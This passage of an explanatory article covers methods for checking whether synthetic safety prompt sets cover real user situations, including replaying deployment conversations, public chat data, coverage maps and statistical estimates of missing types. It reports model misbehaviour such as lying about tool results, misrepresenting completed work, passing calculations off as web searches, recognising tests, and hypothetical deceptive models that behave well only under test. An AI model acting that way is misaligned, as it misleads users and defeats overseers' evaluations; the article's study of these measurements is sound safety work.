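and swapping P and Q gives the score for invented behaviour. An empty cell would make the first score infinite, so Mehri and colleagues added a small amount to every cell. This keeps the score finite, but it also blurs the difference between a behaviour that a simulator never shows and one that it shows rarely, so a developer should still look at the raw counts.

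They also compared two groups of real users with similar goals to get a baseline for how much real samples differ. On coding tasks, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.028 between the two groups and 0.246 between real users and the closest simulator.

The result depended heavily on what was clustered. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the conversations instead of the descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users, because the conversations shared words and subjects. A developer who compares only topics could likewise miss gaps in a prompt set. The study also can't show which goals a generator would miss if it had to invent them, because every simulator received a real user's goal.

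No developer appears to have published a comparison of its alignment prompts with its own traffic. The nearest case is *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a general assistant built at T-Tech for more than 200 internal applications. The team found a gap between the requests from those applications and the contents of public training data, and drew about 20 percent of one part of its training mix from its own logs.

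Their published distances compare a test set with the traffic it came from, and show that choosing prompts for variety makes the set less representative. A random sample matched the mix of applications almost perfectly, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.001, but it was full of near-identical requests written from the same templates. Choosing the most varied prompts raised the distance to 0.683. They compromised by sampling each template in proportion to the square root of its frequency, so that one with 10,000 requests got ten times as many places as one with 100, instead of 100 times as many. This gave a distance of 0.281 and slightly more varied prompts than the method that aimed only at variety.

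### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

A second kind of audit doesn't require labeling prompts by situation. The developer mixes equal numbers of real and synthetic prompts, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and tests it on the rest. Accuracy near 50 percent means the classifier found no usable difference between the two sets.

The classifier's scores for individual prompts are more useful than its accuracy. If c(x) is its estimate of the probability that prompt x is real, and the estimate is well calibrated, then

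p_real(x) / p_synthetic(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

A prompt that scores 0.99 is about 99 times as common in real traffic as in the synthetic set. The pharmacy's developer would soon find the Spanish messages and the delivery questions by reading the real prompts with the highest scores.

A classifier's overall accuracy at telling real prompts from synthetic ones is a poor measure of coverage. Suppose a synthetic set matched real traffic perfectly except that it contained no prompts about overdoses, which make up 1 percent of real traffic. On an equal mix of real and synthetic prompts, the best possible classifier would be right only 50.5 percent of the time, because it couldn't distinguish the other 99 percent of real prompts from synthetic ones.

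High accuracy can be just as misleading, because the classifier may have learned a trivial difference. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), classifiers separated real customer-service conversations from generated ones very accurately, but people struggled to tell one generator's conversations from real ones. The paper leaves open whether the classifiers relied on irrelevant features or the human judges were unreliable.

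The source of real conversations can be detected even in simulators trained on them. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes simulators trained on different collections of real conversations, then given identical goals and the same assistant. A classifier could identify which collection a simulator had learned from with 63 to 92 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If a developer's real prompts come from one product and the seeds for the synthetic set came from another, a classifier that distinguishes the two sets may be detecting the difference between products rather than a gap in coverage. Running the same test on two samples of real traffic would show how much accuracy to expect when there is no gap.

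### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its method of replaying earlier conversations Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide it into five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each message and everything before it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in place of the old model's.
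3. An automated auditor searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Language models with fixed grading instructions count how often each known kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders count again in real traffic, to check the forecast.

A replay audits the model's behaviour in real contexts, not the training set. It could reveal that a new model handles delivery questions badly, but the cause might be missing prompts, poor answers in training or a faulty grader. To learn more, a developer could label the replayed conversations with the scheme from the direct audit, then compare the failure rate in cells that the synthetic prompts fill (C in the formula for coverage bias) with the rate in cells they leave empty (U). Williams and colleagues instead aimed to forecast how often a new model would misbehave.

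They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool results, in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. They compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One used OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that nothing would change from the previous release.

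| Comparison | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction right, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | Challenging prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Direction right, all changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | Challenging prompts: 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Better rate forecast for GPT-5.4 | 6 of 9 categories | Challenging prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Better rate forecast for GPT-5.4 | 11 of 20 categories | Assuming no change: 9 of 20 |

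The advantage in the first row is large, but three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt. A test on which every model scores perfectly can't predict a change in either direction. The challenging prompts are also real messages chosen for difficulty, so the comparison shows what is lost by selecting hard cases rather than by using synthetic ones.

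The simulation showed no overall gain over assuming that rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). It did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is some support for the method, since developers most need to know about large changes. However, nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

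OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after it, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts beat the challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.006), but the first ones did not (p = 0.13). After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. The advantage was then only just significant (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation.

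The simulation was least accurate on calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for passing off calculations as web searches. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate more than tripled.

Coverage error seems to have contributed little to that miss. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. Any difference between the two replays comes from a change in what users were writing. Any difference between GPT-5.4's replay of its own conversations and its real behaviour comes from the artificial setting, such as tools that don't respond as they would in the product. The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setting, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For these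 releases, conversations a few months old were therefore a fairly good frame for new ones, at least among the kinds of conversation in the study.

OpenAI has since made the method part of its release process. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 times when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. That figure measures only how faithful the setting is. The company couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

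Using real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real traffic and 5.1 percent of simulated traffic as tests, compared with nearly 100 percent of conventional tests.

### Situations missing from the logs

A conversation log is also a frame with its own undercoverage. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models), the coding agent Codex, Temporary Chats, employees' own chats and any conversation with an attached file. They also had no data from users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

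The study would exclude the pharmacy's customers if its assistant ran on OpenAI's API. It would also exclude a ChatGPT user who uploads a photo of a packet and asks whether the tablets are safe for a toddler. Risky conversations may be excluded more often than others, because someone about to disclose thoughts of self-harm has more reason than most to open a Temporary Chat or withhold consent. If models handle such conversations worse than average, they will look safer in the logs than they are.

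Logs also go out of date. The GPT-5.4 sample covered two weeks in March 2026, so it included no Christmas or summer holidays. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. Williams and colleagues take this as a reason to use the most recent traffic available, although changes to the system prompt during each release may explain part of the variation. Even the most recent traffic contains no examples of a tool that has not launched yet, and the results are not evidence that the method would still work after such a change.

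Agentic tasks are the largest group of situations missing from the chat logs, and they are difficult to replay. An unreleased model can't safely repeat a task on live systems, where it might delete real files. OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the tools' responses. In a test with 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, a judge model compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated run only 11.6 percent of the time. After the simulator got access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, that rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

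The method worked less well on a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks in which the simulated run passed as real 42.6 percent of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, though that traffic came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and its predecessor received 73, which is a useful comparison between two models on the same work. But the tasks came from engineers at an AI company, and OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about its internal use of the model.

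### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to these logs. To find out how much that matters, OpenAI replaced its own conversations with about 100,000 from WildChat and used them to predict the same rates. These predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

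WildChat predicted GPT-5.1's behaviour better than its data would suggest. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for publishing their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that about two thirds of the conversations they sampled had only one or two user messages, and 3 percent were a single greeting. Yet when GPT-5.1 replayed the conversations, it showed calculator hacking, which could not have occurred in the original chats, at a rate similar to its rate in real use.

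Averages make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. For 95 percent confidence of including the real rate, a WildChat forecast needs a margin of about a factor of 11 in either direction. With that margin, a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies gives a range of about 1 to 110.

In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, they report raw errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors may explain that figure, since the mean error was only 3.6 times for a group of eight categories that includes all six. Still, the forecasts were worst in the categories where WildChat is least useful, because its users had no agents. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which some of the graders relied on. Hiding it raised the mean error for the group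 of eight from 3.6 to 4.0 times.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply showed any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditor. For these models, the WildChat and Petri rankings had 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order, and the rank correlation was 0.973.

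The two methods produced the same ranking, although one used ordinary, rather dated chats and the other used synthetic scenarios about deception and sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking provides much evidence about rare and serious misconduct. They don't know which explanation is correct.

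The second reading needs fewer assumptions, but the rankings might also agree because models improve steadily over time, which would lead any two reasonable tests to rank them similarly. Newer models did do better on both measures. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare models of the same age, or rank them on Petri's most serious scenarios alone. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 changed almost nothing, but that doesn't rule out bias, because o3 is also an OpenAI model. Whatever the explanation, agreement on the order of 11 models doesn't show that either set of prompts can estimate how often a given model fails.

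### Failures too rare to appear

A model may still fail rarely even if a large sample of its replies contains no failures. If it fails with probability p and the n replies are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Zero failures in 100,000 replies are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.003 percent. In a service with a million conversations a day, that could mean 30 failures daily.

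The limit is higher when nobody knows what to look for. With about 700,000 conversations, the same rule gives a limit of 0.0004 percent. Williams and colleagues were searching for new kinds of misbehaviour, though, and didn't want to assume that their auditor would detect a single case. They assumed only that it would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raised the limit to 0.00286 percent, so they needed seven times as much data to get about the same limit as searching 100,000 replies for one known failure.

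Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a run of 458 prompts without a failure shifts the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. For the same shift between one failure in 100,000 and half that rate, Kaur's formula requires about 460,000 prompts without a failure. Between one in ten million and half that rate, it requires 46 million.

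Kaur proposes using a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. If an attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a single failed attack is as informative as roughly 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows either percentage for most real attacks. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as another way to reach rare failures, but it works only if the logs contain the risky conversations.

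All these limits apply only within the frame. They put no limit on the failure rate in situations that the logs leave out.

### Summaries in place of raw conversations

Most of these audits require a person or a model to read private conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study its traffic without staff reading it. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. An algorithm groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system then discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see only the groups that remain.

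A developer could run a system like Clio on both a synthetic prompt set and real traffic, then compare the groups it produces. This would be cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. Clio assigned 94 percent of chats to the right category in a test set of 19,476 with known topics, but a language model had written those chats, and real ones may be harder to sort.

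Tamkin and colleagues have already used Clio to find gaps in monitoring, a related use. They looked for groups of conversations that Claude rated as worrying but that Anthropic's safety classifiers seldom flagged. They found that the classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation. The classifiers also made the opposite error, flagging harmless statistics about monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. A prompt writer might not think of either situation.

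Clio can also show how well a public dataset represents other traffic. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, had more users testing what a model can do. Both patterns were less prominent on Claude.ai. The published Claude.ai results are also incomplete, because they exclude business and API customers.

The privacy protections remove rare situations by design. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from systems of this kind, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum group size. If users disclose thoughts of self-harm in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 has about ten such conversations, and the system would remove a group that small. The developer would need around 500,000 conversations to expect 50, and the algorithm would have to put them all in the same group.

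Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and a small number of authorised staff can trace those results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio still can't prove a behaviour is absent and is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Safety prompt writers without the same access will be working from results that leave out the smallest groups.

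## How can coverage be checked without real conversations?

Before the pharmacy's assistant launches, its developer has no customer conversations to compare with the 10,000 prompts, and outside researchers may never get any. Both can still list the situations that matter and count how many the prompts include. They can also use the methods biologists and census statisticians use to estimate how much a count has missed.

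### Coverage maps

Engineers can't test computer chips or self-driving cars in every situation. In coverage-driven verification, they choose a few dimensions likely to matter, such as weather, road type and other drivers' behaviour, and list possible values for each. They then generate random tests and record how often each combination of values came up and how often the system failed. In June 2026, The Foretellix CTO Blog proposed doing the same for alignment. Foretellix makes testing tools for self-driving cars, and its chief technology officer argues that engineers need this kind of record when they train a system as a whole, because such a system has no separate parts to check one at a time.

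The post suggests six dimensions for a first map: the type of temptation, what the model knows, complicating factors, the agent's role, the severity of the situation and the constitutional principle at stake. It gives illustrative figures for three cells, each combining a temptation with a role. Coverage here means the number of tests run divided by the number expected.

| Cell | Failure rate | Coverage |
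|---|---|---|
| A researcher AI tempted by reputation | 5.2% | 95% |
| An assistant AI tempted by self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |
| A chief executive AI tempted by profit | 0.5% | 23% |

The profit cell has the lowest failure rate but also the fewest tests. If the developer planned 800 tests per cell, 23 percent of that is 184 tests, and a rate of 0.5 percent means one failure. The true rate could then be as high as 3 percent, while the upper limit for the self-preservation cell would be about 2 percent.

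The map also guides training. The developer writes a few training stories for each cell, trains on them, tests the model and writes more stories for the area around each failure. After further reinforcement learning, which might undo some of the good behaviour, the developer tests every cell again. The post recommends using the same map for training and testing so that the two keep covering the same situations. This makes it easier to trace a failure to missing training data, but a situation missing from the map will be missing from both training and testing.

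### Covering every pair

If each of the six dimensions has five values, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 full combinations. The post suggests starting with two dimensions at a time and choosing values for the others at random. There are 15 ways to pick two of the six dimensions, and each has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, for a total of 375 pairs.

Each prompt has a value for all six dimensions, so it covers 15 pairs of values. If no pair repeats, 25 prompts cover all 375. One way to build such a set is to number the values of each dimension from 0 to 4 and use all 25 combinations of the first two dimensions, a and b. The values of the other four are then a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, taking the remainder after division by 5. A set of 25 random prompts would miss about 135 pairs on average, and a 90% chance of covering every pair would require about 200 random prompts.

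Pairwise testing, as *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines it, covers every pair of values but not every larger combination. The 25 prompts contain only 500 of the 2,500 possible triples. If a model misbehaves only when it plays a chief executive, profit is at stake and nobody is checking its work, the set has a one in five chance of including that combination. Covering every triple takes at least 125 prompts, and every combination of four values at least 625. *STELLAR* (2026), a method for testing applications built on language models, treats full coverage of its much larger set of features as infeasible and uses four-way combinations as a baseline for comparison.

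Covering a pair once also reveals very little about how the model behaves there. One good response is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. With a pairwise set, the developer can use relatively few prompts to make sure that no pair on the map is missing, but measuring failure rates takes hundreds of prompts per cell.

In the pharmacy example, even a crude map with language and conversation length among its dimensions would have shown the developer before launch that every prompt was a single message in English.

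### Dimensions that nobody listed

The Foretellix post acknowledges that developers don't know all the right dimensions in advance. Its example is an AI chief executive that quietly agrees on prices with a competitor. If nobody thought of price collusion, there will be no training stories about it and no check to detect it. The author calls such an omission a spec bug and thinks spec bugs are often the most dangerous kind.

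He replies that a map can be extended. Engineers who test self-driving cars read public accident databases for ideas, and alignment researchers could read antitrust cases and accounts of corporate scandals. Anyone with a hunch could add a dimension to a copy of the map, run some tests and discard the copy if they found nothing. After release, the developer could monitor which cells real use falls into. Each of these suggestions brings in information from outside the map, and the developer can't monitor real use before launch.

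The number of dimensions may also be unlimited, because an AI chief executive could run any kind of business. The author suggests testing one kind of business at a time, or organising the map by type of harm, but he calls this perhaps the hardest problem and leaves it open.

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would make every cell look safe. The author argues that constantly generating new random tests with varied technical settings would give the model fewer clues. He also suggests pausing long reinforcement learning runs at intervals to test the model, so that a change is caught before the model becomes good at hiding it. He concedes that none of this would defeat a sufficiently capable model that was already misaligned. Failure rates also mean less against an adversary, who can pick the worst cell every time. He thinks alignment training is mostly a different problem,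 because it starts with a model that behaves well in most situations and tries to keep it that way in unusual ones. That may be true of current models, but the map can't confirm it, because a deceptive model would produce the same low failure rates.

A commenter objected that maps are mostly unnecessary for a company that trains a model to have good character, since chief executives don't become more ethical with experience. The author answered that the map is for finding out where the character training worked and where it failed. He added that a developer who relies on character has written down less about specific situations, and so has more unmapped territory to search.

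His reply is convincing for testing. The case for using a map to choose training prompts is weaker, because Anthropic's advice conversations improved behaviour in situations unlike those in the conversations. The post reports no experiments with language models for either use.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) automates the search for missing cells in a related area, agent safety testing. It derives safety rules from an existing benchmark, then generates new test cases to find unsafe behaviour that those rules don't prevent. In two environments, increasing the number of cases from 10 to 100 revealed more kinds of unsafe behaviour, but each addition revealed fewer new kinds than the last. The slowdown could mean that few kinds remained, or that the generator's new cases were becoming less varied.

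### Estimating what a generator has yet to write

A statistical method from wartime codebreaking can show how close a generator is to running out of ideas. I. J. Good published it in 1953 after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The estimate is

chance that the next item is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of items drawn and f₁ is the number of types that appeared exactly once. Suppose the pharmacy's developer sorts the 10,000 prompts into types by topic and kind of customer, and 20 types appear once. The chance that the next prompt will be of a new type is then about 0.2 percent.

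This works because any of the 10,000 prompts can be treated as the last one drawn. Its type would have been new only if none of the other 9,999 prompts shared it, which is true of the 20 prompts whose types appear once. So 20 of the 10,000 possible last draws would have produced a new type.

A formula by the statistician Anne Chao uses the number of types that appeared once, f₁, and the number that appeared twice, f₂, to estimate how many types are still missing. It puts the number at about f₁²/(2f₂) or more. If 20 types appeared once and ten appeared twice, the generator has yet to produce at least 20 or so types. Statisticians have used similar reasoning to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that without such an estimate, people easily mistake types they haven't seen for types that don't exist.

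Software testers already use both formulas. *STADS* (2018) applies them to fuzzing, the practice of running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. In one test, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths through the program had been taken by exactly one input each. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After another 12 hours, that chance had fallen to less than one in a million, which gave the tester a reason to stop.

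The estimate covers only what the same generator can produce. *STADS* compares a fuzzer to a fishing net, which can't catch anything smaller than its mesh. The pharmacy's 0.2 percent would be correct for a generator restricted to opening questions in English. But 42 percent of the real conversations in the previous section's comparison fell into categories with no synthetic prompts. A low Good–Turing estimate means that running the generator for longer would add little, but the prompt set may still be incomplete.

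The way the generator draws prompts also has to stay the same. When the fuzzer in *STADS* changed its strategy as it learned, the share of the program it had tested rose from 70.5 to 83.3 percent in five minutes, while the statistical forecast was 71.7 percent. Developers often tell a language model to avoid repeating its earlier prompts, which similarly changes the chance of drawing each type. They also delete near-duplicates. If they kept only one prompt of each type, the formula would give 100 percent whatever the true coverage, because every type would appear once. Developers therefore need to apply the formula to a batch written with fixed instructions, before removing duplicates.

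Small samples make the estimate unstable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model was asked 15 times which oil producer was a close ally of the United States. It answered Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three countries appeared only once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 0.20, very close to the example's assumed true value of 0.21. But if one of the Saudi Arabia answers had been Qatar, the estimate would have been 0.13, and if it had been a new country, 0.27.

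The result also depends on what counts as a type. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked language models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems. ChatGPT-4o named 702 valid theorems, which a refined version of the method estimated to be 59 percent of those it could name. When they also counted lemmas, formulas and other named results, the share fell to 40 percent.

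Measured coverage also depends on how finely situations are described. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to situations with too few examples as well as those with none. The paper tests the method on data from wearable sensors and hospital records, not on language models. In one set of sensor data, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement turned 14 activities into 78 states. With a still finer definition, about 95 percent of the wearer's behaviour fell into states with fewer than five examples. A developer could get almost any coverage figure by splitting or merging categories, so a comparison between two prompt sets is meaningful only if both use the same categories.

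### Comparing two lists

Capture–recapture, which biologists use to count animals, estimates what is missing from two lists by how much they overlap. If the lists contain A and B types and share M of them, the estimated total is

N = A × B / M

Suppose one list of customer situations has 60 types, another has 50, and they share 40. The first list contains 40 of the 50 types on the second, or 80 percent. If it contains the same share of all types, there must be 60/0.8 = 75 types in total. The two lists together contain 70, so about five are missing from both. If they shared only 20 types, the estimated total would be 150, and the lists would together contain 90, so about 60 would be missing.

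*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for the method. The lists must be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change an item's chance of being on the other. People must be able to match items between the lists correctly, every item must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and the population must not change while the lists are being compiled.

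Two language models are likely to break the first condition. Suppose there are 150 types of situation, but both models can produce only the same 75. One model lists 60 of those 75 and the other lists 50, each choosing independently. On average they will share 60 × 50 / 75 = 40 types, and the formula will give a total of 75, which is the number the models can produce but only half the number that exist. Since the two lists together cover 70 types, the developer would conclude that only five were missing, when the real number was 80.

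Nothing in the two lists would reveal the mistake. Theodoro (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which estimates how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from its logs. In the experiments, the components that forwarded two logs of the agent's actions failed at the same time. The 95 percent interval estimated from those logs contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Comparing the logs with a separate record of what the agent had changed raised this to 269 runs.

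For the pharmacy, a list from people could provide that separate record. If pharmacists listed 50 types chosen independently from all 150, on average 60 × 50 / 150 = 20 of them would also be among the first model's 60. With an overlap of 20, the formula would give the correct total of 150.

Models' answers tend to be more alike than people's, which supports choosing people over models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open models with volunteers' answers to the same 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, two answers from the same model averaged 0.857, answers from different models averaged 0.750, and answers from different people averaged 0.657. For 245 of the 253 possible pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than different people's answers. The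 other eight pairs each included at least one of two very small models that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English.

A second model should therefore add more than a second run of the first model would, but less than a group of people would. The choice of model may matter too, since *Artificial Hivemind* found that OpenAI's GPT models and Qwen's commercial models were often unusually similar to models from other companies. Both studies compared answers rather than lists of situations, so they don't show how large the shared blind spots are.

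The developer could ask pharmacists, poison helpline staff and patients what people need help with, or survey future users, as Kucia and Gawlik did with students. These people should not see the model's list first, because, like Eckman and Kreuter's fieldworkers, they might not add what it omits. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes a similar precaution in the US Census Bureau's follow-up survey. Interviewers return to a sample of areas after the census, using a new list of addresses instead of the census list. Comparing the survey with the census suggested that the 2020 census had missed 5.8 percent of people in households.

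An average can hide large differences between groups. The census missed an estimated 10.5 percent of Hispanic people and 3.5 percent of non-Hispanic white people. The Census Bureau therefore groups people by characteristics such as race and whether they rent their home before it calculates the totals. A developer could likewise make separate estimates for routine questions, which almost everyone will list, and for emergencies or misuse, which many will leave out.

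Lists written by people and lists written by models can have the same gaps. Few patients will tell a surveyor that they plan to misuse a medicine, and a model with strict safeguards may also refuse to list such misuse. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because with only two, researchers can't tell whether the sources depend on each other. A third language model would be a poor choice, since it might have the same blind spots as the first two.

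The estimate can also be too high. If the developer asks pharmacists only for unusual situations that a computer might miss, the lists might share just ten types, and the estimated total would rise to 300. The estimate also depends on how types are matched. Someone has to decide, for example, whether "took someone else's tablets" on one list is the same type as "possible overdose" on the other. If a strict judge finds 30 matches instead of 40, the estimate in the first example rises from 75 to 100. In Theodoro's experiments, by contrast, matching records by what an action did, without an exact identifier, sometimes paired different actions and made the estimates unreliable.

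Theodoro cites related work that estimates how complete a security audit is and how many labelling errors a dataset contains, but none on prompt sets. The statistics are well established, but no one has tested whether two lists of user situations can be independent enough for them to apply.

### Counting features inside the model

*Qwen-Scope*, published in May 2026, looks for gaps in the model's internal activity instead of in a list of situations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a language or a type of threat. The experiment used about 65,000 features from one layer of Qwen3-8B.

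A language model scored written descriptions of the features for their relevance to safety training. The Qwen team then looked for relevant features that no prompt in a sample from WildJailbreak activated. For each missing feature, a language model wrote a direct prompt and several adversarial versions, and the team kept only the prompts that activated it. Coverage, the share of target features that at least one example activates, reached 99.74 percent, well above that of the same number of ordinary synthetic safety prompts.

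That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the team selected prompts that activated those features. In a more informative test of whether the prompts improved training, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions together with different sets of safety examples.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
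| 8,000 from WildJailbreak | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 ordinary synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak, 4,000 written for missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 from WildJailbreak | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Training on prompts written for missing features gave 5.75 points higher safety accuracy than training on the same number of ordinary synthetic prompts, and almost matched training on 120,000 WildJailbreak examples. But the whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and the model complied with harmful requests more often. Safety accuracy weights these two kinds of error equally. If a developer considers an unsafe answer more than about four times as bad as a needless refusal, the ordinary synthetic prompts produced the better model.

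The result also doesn't show that coverage caused the improvement, because the two sets of synthetic prompts differed in how the team wrote and selected them as well as in how many features they activated. A cleaner test would use only prompts written from feature descriptions and vary only the number of features covered. The test prompts came from WildJailbreak too, so the experiment can't show whether the model improved in situations that WildJailbreak leaves out.

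*Qwen-Scope* describes feature coverage as a proxy, but it may not reliably indicate coverage of situations. A feature counts as covered after a single activation. If a feature for overdoses responds to any mention of one, a short English question covers it, and the developer gets no warning that the prompts lack Spanish speakers or disclosures late in a conversation. The model may also have no separate feature for a situation it doesn't recognise. And different situations may activate the same features in new combinations. *RACC* (2026) addresses this last problem by also counting which pairs of safety concepts occur together inside the model, but like other pairwise testing, this can miss gaps in larger combinations.

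Older coverage measures based on single neurons also give reason for caution. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested several of them on language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. The measures generally rose when a test set became more diverse, in 26 of 33 comparisons for one kind of diversity and 30 for another. But inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32 percent more than inputs with harmless noise, so the measures were mostly responding to novelty. Features from a sparse autoencoder are easier to interpret than neurons and may work better, but a developer should first check that filling a gap in feature coverage reduces failures on prompts from an independent source.

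### Choosing a method

The methods find different gaps, and none of them replaces the others.

| Method | What it needs | Gap it can find | Gap it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage map | A list of dimensions and values | Listed combinations with few or no prompts | Situations that differ in an unlisted way |
| Good–Turing | Many prompts drawn in the same way and sorted into types | How often the generator would still write something new | Situations the generator can't write |
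| Capture–recapture | Two independent lists and consistent matching | The number of types missing from both lists | Which types they are, or blind spots the lists share |
| Feature coverage | Access to the model's internal activity and descriptions of its features | Known safety concepts that no prompt activates | Missing situations that activate familiar features |

A coverage map is the best place for the pharmacy's developer to start, because it takes little work and leads directly to new prompts. A Good–Turing estimate can then show when the generator has little left to add, and a list from pharmacists can supply situations the generator would never have written. Even if that list is too dependent on the generator's prompts to give a reliable estimate of the total number of situations, every situation found only on the pharmacists' list is a gap the developer can fill. Checkervarty's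 transfer measure can suggest which cells are least likely to benefit from training on the others, although synthetic data tends to make transfer look better than it is.

The developer still doesn't know what share of future conversations each gap represents. Capture–recapture may suggest that 60 types of situation are missing, but these could make up 1 percent of future conversations or 40 percent. The coverage bias depends on that share and on how often the model fails in those situations. The developer can estimate the failure rate by writing prompts for a missing type and testing the model on them, but the share has to come from outside the prompt set, such as from a pharmacist's guess or a helpline's call records. Without the shares, the developer can report a failure rate for each cell but has no sound basis for combining these rates into one figure for all customers.
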